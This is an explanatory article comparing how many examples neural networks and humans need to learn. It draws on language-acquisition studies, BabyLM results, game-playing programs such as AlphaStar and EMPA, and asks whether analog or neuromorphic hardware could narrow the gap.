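# Sample efficiency in neural networks and brains, and whether analog hardware could close the gap

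## Examples, energy and hardware: what is being compared

Sample efficiency measures how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. People do well by this measure. In the 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading language model. A token is the unit of text such a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. The data gap is the ratio between the data a network needs and the data a person needs for comparable performance.

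Brains and computers also differ physically. A brain runs on about 20 watts and stores memories in the same connections that process information, while data-centre chips each draw hundreds of watts and fetch data from separate memory. Some researchers suspect that this difference explains part of the data gap, and that more brainlike hardware would learn from fewer examples. Such hardware might also use less energy, but that is a separate claim. Energy efficiency means how little energy a system uses per operation or completed task, regardless of how many examples it learned from.

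### How a neural network learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f, so its output is y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). A weight, or parameter, is an adjustable number that sets the strength of one connection. Large language models have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion.

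Training usually starts from random weights. In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), Carver Mead, the engineer who introduced brain-inspired analog chips in the 1980s, describes one training step as two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, and the error is the difference between that output and the desired one. In the backward pass, error signals travel through the same weights in the opposite direction, which gives every connection its own error value. Each weight then shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This procedure, called backpropagation, avoids having to nudge each of a billion weights separately to find its effect on the error.

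Engineers usually run a batch of examples through the network together, average the corrections and update the weights once. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to make predictions across a broad body of data, such as the next token in text from the web. Later stages adjust the same weights for particular uses.

After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can still pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input, which is called in-context learning. The example changes the temporary values passing through the network but not its weights. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes the input window as "a fixed buffer, wiped between sessions", so the model loses what it picked up when the session ends.

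A developer can write such gains into the weights afterwards. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a test in which a language model first learned in context from its own trial and error, and the researchers then distilled what it had learned into its weights. The model solved 51.4% of a set of software tasks on average. A standard reinforcement learning method, which adjusts weights directly by trial and error, reached 17.7% while using 9.6 times as many interactions. The interaction count leaves out the enormous body of text that made the in-context learning possible.

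### What a figure for sample efficiency depends on

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) counts the samples an algorithm needs to reach a given performance level. If N(p) is the smallest number of examples after which a learner scores at least p on a task, the data gap at that level is the network's N(p) divided by the person's. Other researchers fix the number of examples and compare the scores. *AltNet* (2025), for instance, compares learning programs after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps of interaction. Either way, each result describes one point on a learning curve and is limited evidence about the learner in general.

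Measured sample efficiency depends on both the task and the target level of performance. Dorner found that sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games and every 4 to 9 months on simulated control tasks with image input, with the rate depending on the particular task and target level. A program that improves quickly and then stalls will look efficient against a low target but may never reach a high one.

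Whether a program or a person learns faster can depend on whether learning is measured in time or in number of games. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, surpasses human champions within days, while the champions trained for years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that the program learns much faster than they do. Measured by the number of games played, however, people learn faster. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes puts AlphaZero's training at 40 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000.

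Learners also differ in their priors, the assumptions they hold before they meet the data for a task. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that learning from data requires assumptions about the data. On the theory Chollet adopts, human infants start with several: that objects persist and move as wholes, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be added and compared, and that space has distances and an inside and outside. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. A developer who builds enough knowledge of a task into a program can get any score on it from very few examples, but that score is almost no evidence of how well the program learns. Most neural networks have the opposite handicap of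 too little built-in knowledge. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) note in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* that networks often start from random weights, while a brain starts from structure that generations of selection have shaped.

A teenager learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours, while companies have trained self-driving systems on billions of miles. The 2026 essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, on the forum LessWrong, calls the comparison unfair because the teenager brings nearly two decades of seeing, moving and handling objects. Patel replies to this kind of objection that even with those years included, the companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong essay, agrees that the bare figures mislead but adds that no existing algorithm could learn to drive like a person from eighteen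 years of general experience followed by thirty hours at the wheel. The essay's author gives about 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could do it with roughly two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is still several hundred times the teenager's practice. Prior experience plainly accounts for some of the gap, but neither side has an experiment that measures how much.

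### Energy and examples

Training energy is roughly the energy per example, times the number of examples, times the number of passes over them. A more efficient chip lowers the energy per example but does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed.

Mead estimates that his proposed analog chip could run a trained network of a trillion weights on a ten-thousandth of the power of a comparable digital chip. But the weights would come from ordinary training, so the network would still need just as many training examples. Chips already in use follow the same pattern. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most brain-inspired processors run models that engineers first trained on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, or on other conventional hardware.

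Other learners use fewer examples but more energy. A common method in reinforcement learning is to raise the replay ratio, the number of weight updates per step of interaction, so that the program reuses its old experience more often. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, took a similar approach with text. Using conventional hardware, they limited language models to 200 million training tokens and trained them with far more computing than is usual for that amount of data. They estimate that, with unlimited computing, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best method.

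Language models use less energy per word than the brain, but frontier models use far more energy to learn. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a typical speaking rate of 200 words a minute and gets about 6 joules per word. Language models on current Nvidia chips use less than that. For learning, Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy needed to train a model of only 10 billion weights with 25 years of human life at 100 watts for the whole body, which comes to about 22 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues put the training of a frontier model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, about 2,300 times as much as those 25 years. Part of that ratio comes from the data gap, since every extra token takes energy to process.

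Keeping memory and processing apart makes each operation on a computer use a lot of energy, but it does not explain why a neural network needs so many examples. The same training program, given the same data on a chip that used less energy to access memory, would arrive at much the same weights. Zador and colleagues nevertheless present inefficiency in energy and in data as one problem, and trace it to the separation of memory and processing.

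### Parallel hardware and parallel experience

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which fire less than once a second on average and are connected by between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. It is parallel hardware, meaning that many neurons and synapses work at the same time, in this case on a single stream of experience.

AI systems can also gain experience in parallel, by processing many examples or running many copies of the learner at once. A thousand copies of a driving simulator gather a thousand hours of driving in one hour. This shortens training, but the learner still uses a thousand hours of experience. This is how AlphaZero can learn in fewer days than people do while needing more games.

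Digital chips use less energy per example when they process many examples in parallel, because their weights have to travel from memory to the processor and one transfer can serve a whole batch. For trained language models, Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as approximately m + k/b, where m is the energy each input needs for itself, k is the fixed energy of moving the weights, and b is the number of inputs in the batch. In a batch of a hundred, each input therefore accounts for only a hundredth of k. A brain's synapses stay where they are, so it has no such transfer energy to spread across inputs and can deal with one moment at a time.

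### Four kinds of hardware

Digital computers represent everything in bits. Their circuits restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so errors do not build up and anyone can copy a trained network exactly onto another machine. Their weakness is that they have to move a lot of data. An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes in its larger on-chip cache, so the weights of a big model must stream continually from main memory to the cache. Mead estimates that digital hardware uses more than 1,000 times as much energy as it otherwise would because so few signals are used where they originate.

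Analog computing uses continuous physical quantities, such as voltage and current, instead of bits, so a single transistor can do the work of a digital multiplier. *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), a short overview, claims that analog computation is more accurate than digital, which is hard to reconcile with Mead's account of the engineering. Analog signals pick up noise at each stage, transistors differ slightly from one another, and a practical chip would have to clean up its signals every few layers.

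In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the weights are stored. Mead's proposed chip holds each weight as electric charge on the transistor that multiplies by it. A digital chip can also use this idea by placing small memories beside its processing units, so analog circuits are not required.

A neuromorphic chip has a design based on nervous systems, usually with local memory and units that communicate in spikes, brief pulses sent only when there is something to signal. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes neuromorphic cores as analog, digital or hybrid. Intel's Loihi 2 and the research chip SpiNNaker2 are digital, while BrainScaleS-2 mixes analog and digital circuits. Writers often don't clearly distinguish "neuromorphic" from "analog". *Neuromorphic Computing* lists analog computation as a property of neuromorphic systems,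 then gives Loihi, a digital chip, as an example.

### Three routes from hardware to data savings

Analog hardware could make computing cheaper, which would allow larger models or more computation on each example. Kim and colleagues' result suggests that extra computing can reduce the data needed, but by how much is less certain. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula that relates a language model's error to its size and its training data, that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold. That limit applies to one training method, and a better method may have a different limit. Analog hardware would only lower the cost of saving data this way, since GPUs could achieve the same savings for more money.

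New hardware could also make different learning rules practical. Backpropagation must send precise, synchronised error signals back through the whole network, which suits a digital computer but seems difficult for a brain. A local learning rule changes a connection using only signals available at that connection, so it fits naturally on a chip whose memory is spread among its processing units. Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for "mortal computation", in which learned knowledge depends on one particular piece of hardware, relies on finding a good rule of roughly this sort. The LessWrong essay gives two reasons for doubt: biologically inspired rules are adapted to the constraints of living tissue, and so far they do not match backpropagation on large models. A rule that is cheaper to run saves data only if it also learns more from each example. Researchers can test this before building a chip by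 simulating the rule, though slowly, on an ordinary computer.

The remaining possibility is learning in place, where a system goes on changing its weights as it works. Zador and colleagues observe that a self-driving car that meets an unusual junction today learns from it only after the company has pooled the fleet's data and sent out a new model. A machine that could learn on the spot might need to meet the junction only once. Loihi and SpiNNaker already support training on the chip. But in a longer report from the same workshop, also titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note that attempts at continual learning in language models degrade what the models learned earlier, and a network would have that problem on any chip. Hardware affects energy use more directly. Once every copy of a model has learned different things, their weights differ, and a GPU can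 no longer spread the energy of moving one set of weights over a large batch of users.

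## A child and a language model learning language

The data gap is easier to estimate for language than for driving, because researchers have recorded how much speech children hear and some developers publish the size of their training corpora. Published estimates still range from about a thousandfold to about a millionfold, mostly because they compare different children, ages and models.

### Words heard and words trained on

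In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2026) pools transcripts from 42 children and estimates that adults say about 1,537 words an hour to a child. At 12 waking hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month and about 20 million by the third birthday. A child one standard deviation above the average hears 1.7 times as much. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a range of 3 to 7 million words a year and conclude that a 12-year-old has encountered up to 100 million.

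An earlier article, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), gives a wider range. A child in a talkative home hears up to a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. Someone who also reads two or three books a week could reach 400 million by age 20. A child who hears little speech may get only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by age five.

On the other side, Frank's 2023 article gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Wilcox and colleagues give 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, and the LessWrong essay gives 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Converting tokens to words at three quarters of a word each, and dividing by four of the human estimates, produces these ratios:

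| Human learner | Words met | GPT-3 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 63,000 | 1.9 million | 5 million |
| Average three-year-old | 20 million | 19,000 | 560,000 | 1.5 million |
| Twelve-year-old, upper estimate | 100 million | 3,800 | 110,000 | 300,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 940 | 28,000 | 75,000 |

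The published estimates fall within the range in this table. In 2023 Frank compared people with GPT-3 and its near contemporaries and found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives three or four. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the gap at close to a millionfold, which is right only if he compares the top of his range for frontier models, 200 trillion tokens, with 200 million for a person. With 10 trillion tokens, the gap is 50,000-fold. Patel also counts the human total in words, at 2,000 an hour, but calls them tokens, which makes the human figure about a quarter too low.

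The ratios have grown because training corpora have grown. Llama 4 Scout's corpus is 80 times the size of GPT-3's, while children hear about as much language as they did in 2020. Developers added the data to improve performance, so the higher ratio does not mean that the newer model is a worse learner.

The definition of the data gap requires comparing learners at equal performance, and none of these ratios does that. A three-year-old cannot write software, whereas 17% of Llama 3's corpus is code, and such corpora tend to include text in dozens of languages. In other ways the child is ahead. Frank points out in a 2023 article that even a child who has heard little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while a model trained on that much text produces incoherent continuations and cannot learn in context. Frank also warns that some of the apparent gap may come from testing,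 because researchers give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with a lot of help.

### Training models on a child's share of words

A fairer test holds the number of words fixed and compares what each learner has acquired. A group of linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists has run such a test, the BabyLM Challenge, as an annual competition since 2023. Entrants train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words in the Strict division, or 10 million in Strict-Small. The organisers supply a corpus. More than half of it is transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest includes children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles.

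The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. According to Wilcox and colleagues, who organised the first round, a model called ELC-BERT won both divisions, scoring 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after 10 million. Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on a vastly larger corpus, scored 84%. People score a few points more than the best entries. For this kind of judgement, about as many words as a child hears are nearly enough, and trillions more add little. Llama 2 did better on tests of meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another, scoring 84% against ELC-BERT's 78%. However, the organisers gave the small models extra training for those tests and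 only showed Llama 2 examples in its input.

ELC-BERT learned quite differently from a child. It was trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, while a listener has only the words that came before. It also went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times, and its smaller version made over 2,000 passes. When Wilcox and colleagues trained the same design with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly, to the level of other leading entries.

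Researchers disagree about whether repetition should count as extra data. Wilcox and colleagues note that brains replay memories, so a single experience may teach more than once. Byrnes replies that people replaying a memory are mostly not attending to their senses, so replay replaces new input instead of adding to it. As a compromise, from 2025 the organisers capped total exposure, including repeats, at 1 billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small, or about ten passes through each dataset.

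Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report mixed results under that cap. They average each model's scores on language tasks and on measures of how closely its behaviour resembles people's. In Strict, no new entry matched GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 43.5, and the best new entry averaged 39.0. In Strict-Small, a model that divides its work among specialised subnetworks averaged 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. Its score was close to GPT-BERT's in Strict, though it was trained on a tenth as many words.

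The most popular idea in both rounds was a curriculum, which means training the model on simple sentences before hard ones. In the first round, this brought only marginal gains. One team, whose system CLIMB won an award for its negative result, varied the measure of difficulty, the vocabulary and the training objective, and found no curriculum that helped consistently.

Adding images did no better. The 2025 round's only entry trained on captioned pictures averaged 19.9 on the text tests, below the organisers' own image-and-text baseline of 31.1. This may be partly because the organisers supplied image data already processed by another network, so entrants could not train the visual and verbal parts of their models together.

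Charpentier and colleagues also opened a division for interaction because children learn by talking with people. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and a Llama model scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Even with this help, the entry averaged 37.6, well below the text-only baseline. The Llama model had been trained on a huge corpus, which the rules did not count against the small model.

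Changing the model's architecture or its training objective did work, for instance by training it on the words it predicted least accurately. In the two text-only divisions of 2025, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of computing and the score. Architecture and training objective are both part of the software, so the competition is evidence that changing a learner's method can alter its sample efficiency on the same hardware.

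For the 2026 round, the organisers merged the image and interaction divisions into the text ones, citing few entries and weak results (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). They added a division in which entrants split 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese, adjusted for how much text each language needs to express the same content. They kept the two English limits, which are still set in words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one Strict-Small entry, explains that token counts cannot replace word counts because one word may produce several tokens.

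Models at this scale cannot yet do in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace the extra training in their tests with examples in the model's input, but gave up because the small models could not use the examples reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal circuits for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the most that a 12-year-old has heard. This gap is much smaller than those in the table, but forming the circuits is only a first step towards learning a board game from its rules.

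### Children learn faster as they go

BabyLM mostly compares models at the end of training, whereas Frank's 2026 study follows learning over time. It uses checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The study covers 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese, with at least three checklists for each child.

Psychologists often describe word learning as accumulation. Each word has a bucket, each hearing adds a drop, and the child starts to say the word when its bucket is full. In the simplest version every drop is the same size. Frank's "accelerating accumulator" lets the drops grow as the child gets older. The probability that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

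P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)), with θ = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log 365

Here t is age in months, ξ is the child's efficiency at 18 months, and 365 is the number of waking hours in a month. The odds of saying any given word rise in proportion to t^κ, so κ sets how quickly ability grows with age. If κ is 1, the drops stay the same size, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. If κ is 11, it multiplies them by about 2,000. Recordings from four other groups of children showed no clear change in the hourly amount of speech over these ages, so Frank treats age as a measure of words heard.

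The fitted exponents ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets, and the model estimated an exponent above 1 for 99.5% of children. With κ fixed at 1, the model fit the data far worse and predicted that children would learn the checklist words between 5 months and 254 months of age (just over 21 years). The accelerating version predicted a range of 14 to 35 months. Frank writes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

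Frank then trained GPT-2 models, an older design with 124 million weights, on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. For each of 609 words, Frank measured how improbable the word was in its proper context under the model, and fitted a curve to the decline in this improbability as training data increased. The steepness of the curve, which is in the same units as κ, had a median of 1.16.

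These first curves came from repeated passes through one corpus, which is unlike a child's experience, so Frank trained another 180 models on corpora of increasing size, from half a million to 24 million words. He again found no acceleration. The result also does not depend on using different statistics for children and models. When Frank fitted the type of curve used for the models to the children's data, the medians for the five datasets ran from 6.3 to 10.2, even before a correction for averaging over many children.

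The models' steady pace follows from the usual scaling law for language models, L = E + B/D^β, where L is the prediction error, E is the part no amount of data can remove, D is the number of words, and B and β are constants fitted to the results. Frank's models had a β of about 0.32, so each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining error above E. That share was the same at half a million words as at 24 million. The corresponding share for the children rose with experience. If this holds up, no single ratio can describe the data gap, because the gap widens as the child becomes a better learner.

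The acceleration has two main possible causes. Memory and processing speed improve greatly over the first three years, so an older child may learn more from each sentence. Children may also learn how to learn, by using words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Frank notes a difficulty with the second explanation. In an earlier simulation by Mitchell and McMurray, known words made later ones easier to learn, but this could not create acceleration unless the mix of easy and hard words already produced it. Simpler or better-ordered speech is a less likely cause, because parents do not usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and curricula have not helped the models.

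The parents' checklists record what a child says, so a child who understands a word but cannot yet pronounce it counts as not knowing it. Some of the measured acceleration may therefore be growth in speaking ability. The exponent also describes change with age, and the study did not vary how much speech children heard. A two-year-old has heard more words and has a more mature brain than a one-year-old, and the model cannot separate the two effects. The contrast with GPT-2 is still large, but it applies to the first three years of life and to small models with conventional training. Frank leaves open whether models with strong in-context learning would accelerate.

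### Grammar that children rarely hear

Linguists have long argued that children know more grammar than their input could have taught them. Noam Chomsky made this argument, called the poverty of the stimulus, influential in the 1960s. To turn "The boy who is crying can swim" into a question, a child must move "can", the verb of the main clause, and not "is", which comes first. Sentences that would show which verb to move are very rare in speech to children, yet children learn the correct rule. Chomsky concluded that they are born with knowledge specific to language.

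Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, test the argument on four rules of English. The first is question formation. The second, binding, requires "himself" or "herself" to refer to someone in its own clause, so "The boy said the girl likes herself" is acceptable and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not. The third prevents questions such as "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and the fourth covers when "want to" can become "wanna". The researchers trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of child-appropriate text. At the three smaller sizes, they also trained models on the same text after removing every sentence that directly demonstrates one of the rules.

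Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, scored above chance on all four even when trained on 10 million words with no direct examples, though only barely on binding (53%) and questions (56%). These results weaken the claim that the rules can't be learned without inborn grammar, since the models had none. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference.

Training on more words improved some scores more than others. With 100 million words, the transformers reached 92% on "wanna" but only 52% on question formation, which is no better than guessing. On binding, the transformer's score rose from 53% at 10 million words through 57% and 62% to 73%. It was still rising at the largest training size, although Yang and colleagues say that their models level off at about 75%. Progress beyond that size does seem slow, since a GPT-2 model with the same architecture,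 trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored only 77.5%. The far larger GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test.

Children's scores on binding rise from 57.5% at around age four to 89% soon after six. By then, Frank estimates, an average child has heard a little over 40 million words. The transformers scored 62 to 65% after 50 million words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because children in the older experiments acted out sentences or produced their own, whereas the models only had to choose between two sentences. In the experiment on questions, younger children scored 38% and older ones 80%, on a task where chance was not 50%.

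These results are less encouraging than those from the first BabyLM round, where Wilcox and colleagues found that models did as well on the BLiMP tests linguists cite in this debate as on the rest. Good scores on a broad grammar test evidently do not guarantee good scores on its hardest constructions.

Yang and colleagues also gave small models three aids drawn from studies of human learning: early practice on nested brackets, attention guided by the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a short memory that lengthens during training. The aids improved scores on broad grammar tests, but each helped with only some of the four rules, so it remains possible that children combine several.

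### The sensory stream

All these comparisons count words, but children take in much more than words. A child who has already seen horses and stripes needs only to hear the name when someone points at a zebra, while a model that reads only text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that appear around "zebra". Frank's 2023 article lists sensory experience as one of three possible explanations for children's efficiency, along with social interaction and what children inherit through evolution. A stronger version of the idea holds that children do not learn from less data, because the amount of data reaching their eyes exceeds that in any text corpus.

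The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case with a calculation in 2024, which the LessWrong essay reproduces and corrects. LeCun took 2 million optic nerve fibres for the two eyes, 10 bytes per second for each fibre and 16,000 waking hours by the age of four:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1.15 petabytes

A corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes, so on these figures the four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as the model. Under the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much.

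The essay finds the rate per fibre too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre per second, where LeCun had 10 bytes, or 80 bits. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding only a fifth. The corrected rate is 12 million bits a second. Over 200 million waking seconds, a 12-year-old receives

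12 million bits × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 300 terabytes

LeCun's rate over the same time gives about 4 petabytes, 13 times as much. Text corpora have since grown to 40 trillion tokens, or 80 terabytes. With the lower estimate and the larger corpora, the child's advantage shrinks from 170-fold to about fourfold.

The essay's preferred figure is fifteenfold, which counts only the information in the text, about 4 bits per token instead of the 16 used to store it. The comparison is uneven because the child's visual input is not reduced in the same way. What a child sees is highly repetitive from one moment to the next. The retina removes some of this repetition, but the essay acknowledges that more remains over longer stretches of time. Nobody has measured how much the visual stream would shrink if only its information were counted.

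Patel counts sensory tokens instead and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than the tokens in a frontier model's training text. Over 18 years of waking life, that is between a few dozen and perhaps a thousand tokens per second. At 4 bits per token, the corrected retinal rate would be 3 million tokens per second. Whether the child has much more data than the model or much less therefore depends on how finely one divides the visual scene, so counting bits cannot settle which of them learns more efficiently.

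People born blind provide a more direct test of whether visual data explains human efficiency. Byrnes and Patel both argue that if it did, blind people should learn far less well, yet they are as intelligent and capable as anyone else except at tasks that require sight. Yang and colleagues make the narrower point that blind children acquire language, citing research by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman. Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people and adds that a fair comparison would also count the images in a frontier model's training data.

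The strength of the argument from blind children depends on how much of the sensory stream is visual. Byrnes recalls a figure of more than 99%, which he says is unchecked and controversial. If that figure is right, a blind 12-year-old would have received at most about 3 terabytes, a small fraction of the text corpus, and the sensory explanation would be hard to defend. The essay's guess is that hearing, touch, balance and body sense might together supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then receive about half the usual stream, still several times the text corpus, and the argument would be much weaker.

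Similar ability in adulthood is also not evidence that people learned at similar speeds. A blind child might need more speech to reach the same vocabulary, or might learn from touch what others learn from sight. Deafblind people have even less sensory input, but they still have touch, smell and movement, and they act on the world and get responses from it. Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites measurements of how many words such learners need. Patel also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but gives no count of the signing they see. People can become fluent and intelligent without sight, but to find out how much sight reduces the number of words a child needs, researchers would need vocabulary records like Frank's from blind and deafblind children whose language input they had also measured.

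## People and machines learning an unfamiliar game

Games allow a more controlled comparison than language does. A person and a program can start the same new game, researchers can count every action each takes, and a designer can change how much the screen reveals.

### AlphaStar and thousands of years of play

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, and outranked 99.8% of active human players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Versions of the program then played one another for 44 days. The developers gave no total for this self-play, but the LessWrong essay derives one from their description. Twelve agents trained at once, each on about 25,000 new steps a second,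 and an average step covered 0.369 seconds of play:

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 3.8 million seconds ≈ 420 billion seconds, or about 13,300 years

That total covers the whole group, and one agent's share is about 1,100 years. A rough check supports this, since each agent had 16,000 matches running at a time, which would add up to 1,900 years at normal speed. DeepMind's figure of up to 200 years per agent, which bit-tech reported, refers to an earlier version from January 2019.

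The essay contrasts this with a person, who can become competitive in well under a year. But most competitive players are not Grandmasters, so the comparison is between different levels of skill. AlphaStar outranked 84% of players after imitation alone. At ten minutes a game, the recordings it imitated last about 162,000 hours, or 150 times what someone plays in a year at three hours a day. One agent's share of the self-play is about 9,000 times that year of practice. As with language, the size of the data gap depends heavily on the target level of skill.

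Vinyals and colleagues found the human recordings critical to AlphaStar's success. A program that explores at random will almost never find the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and use it well. The recordings gave AlphaStar a prior that favoured sensible play.

### Removing what people already know

People also bring priors to an unfamiliar game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much these priors help by changing a game so that players could no longer use them. In the original platform game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. Players were not told the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version, and all versions had the same underlying structure and shortest route.

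| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background textures hide where one can walk or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects given misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
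| Background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed together | about 20 |

Knowing specific facts, such as that keys open doors, saved people time. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key first, but when the key was drawn as a plain block, only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door. General assumptions mattered even more. People expect anything that stands out from the background to be worth visiting, and things that look alike to behave alike.

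With all these cues gone, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original game. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, and the time limit was 30 minutes.

To check that the altered games were not just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller version. The program had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders, and hiding them made no significant difference to its performance. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so builds in one useful prior, that similar patches should be treated alike.

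Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that people stop looking impressive once they lose their priors, which suggests that their learning algorithm resembles ordinary ones. Dubey and colleagues' numbers support only part of this. In the smaller game, people made roughly 3,000 inputs a minute, or about 60,000 in 20 minutes. The program needed about 4 million to solve the same game, so people kept an advantage of more than sixtyfold. The program could not solve the larger game, which people finished even without the cues. But people still understood gravity and arrow keys and had a lifetime of practice at seeing, so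 the experiment cannot show whether any of their advantage came from a better way of learning.

### Giving a program human assumptions

The opposite experiment is to build human priors into a program. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) does this with a program called EMPA and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA and the human players saw the objects only as coloured blocks.

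EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that some objects move or pursue goals, and that things change only when objects touch. It writes its guesses about the rules in a small programming language for describing games. With ten types of object, this language can express more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA ranks them by Bayes' rule:

p(rules | what happened) ∝ p(what happened | rules) × p(rules)

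EMPA starts by treating all of these rule sets as equally likely, so its strong assumptions lie in what the language can express. It then uses its best current guess at the rules to simulate the game and plan ahead. If the player has never touched a red block, EMPA plans to touch one, because the result will rule out many possible games.

Tsividis and colleagues scored efficiency as

κ = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

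EMPA came within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the typical person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won the rest after a million. EMPA failed badly on many games when the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves.

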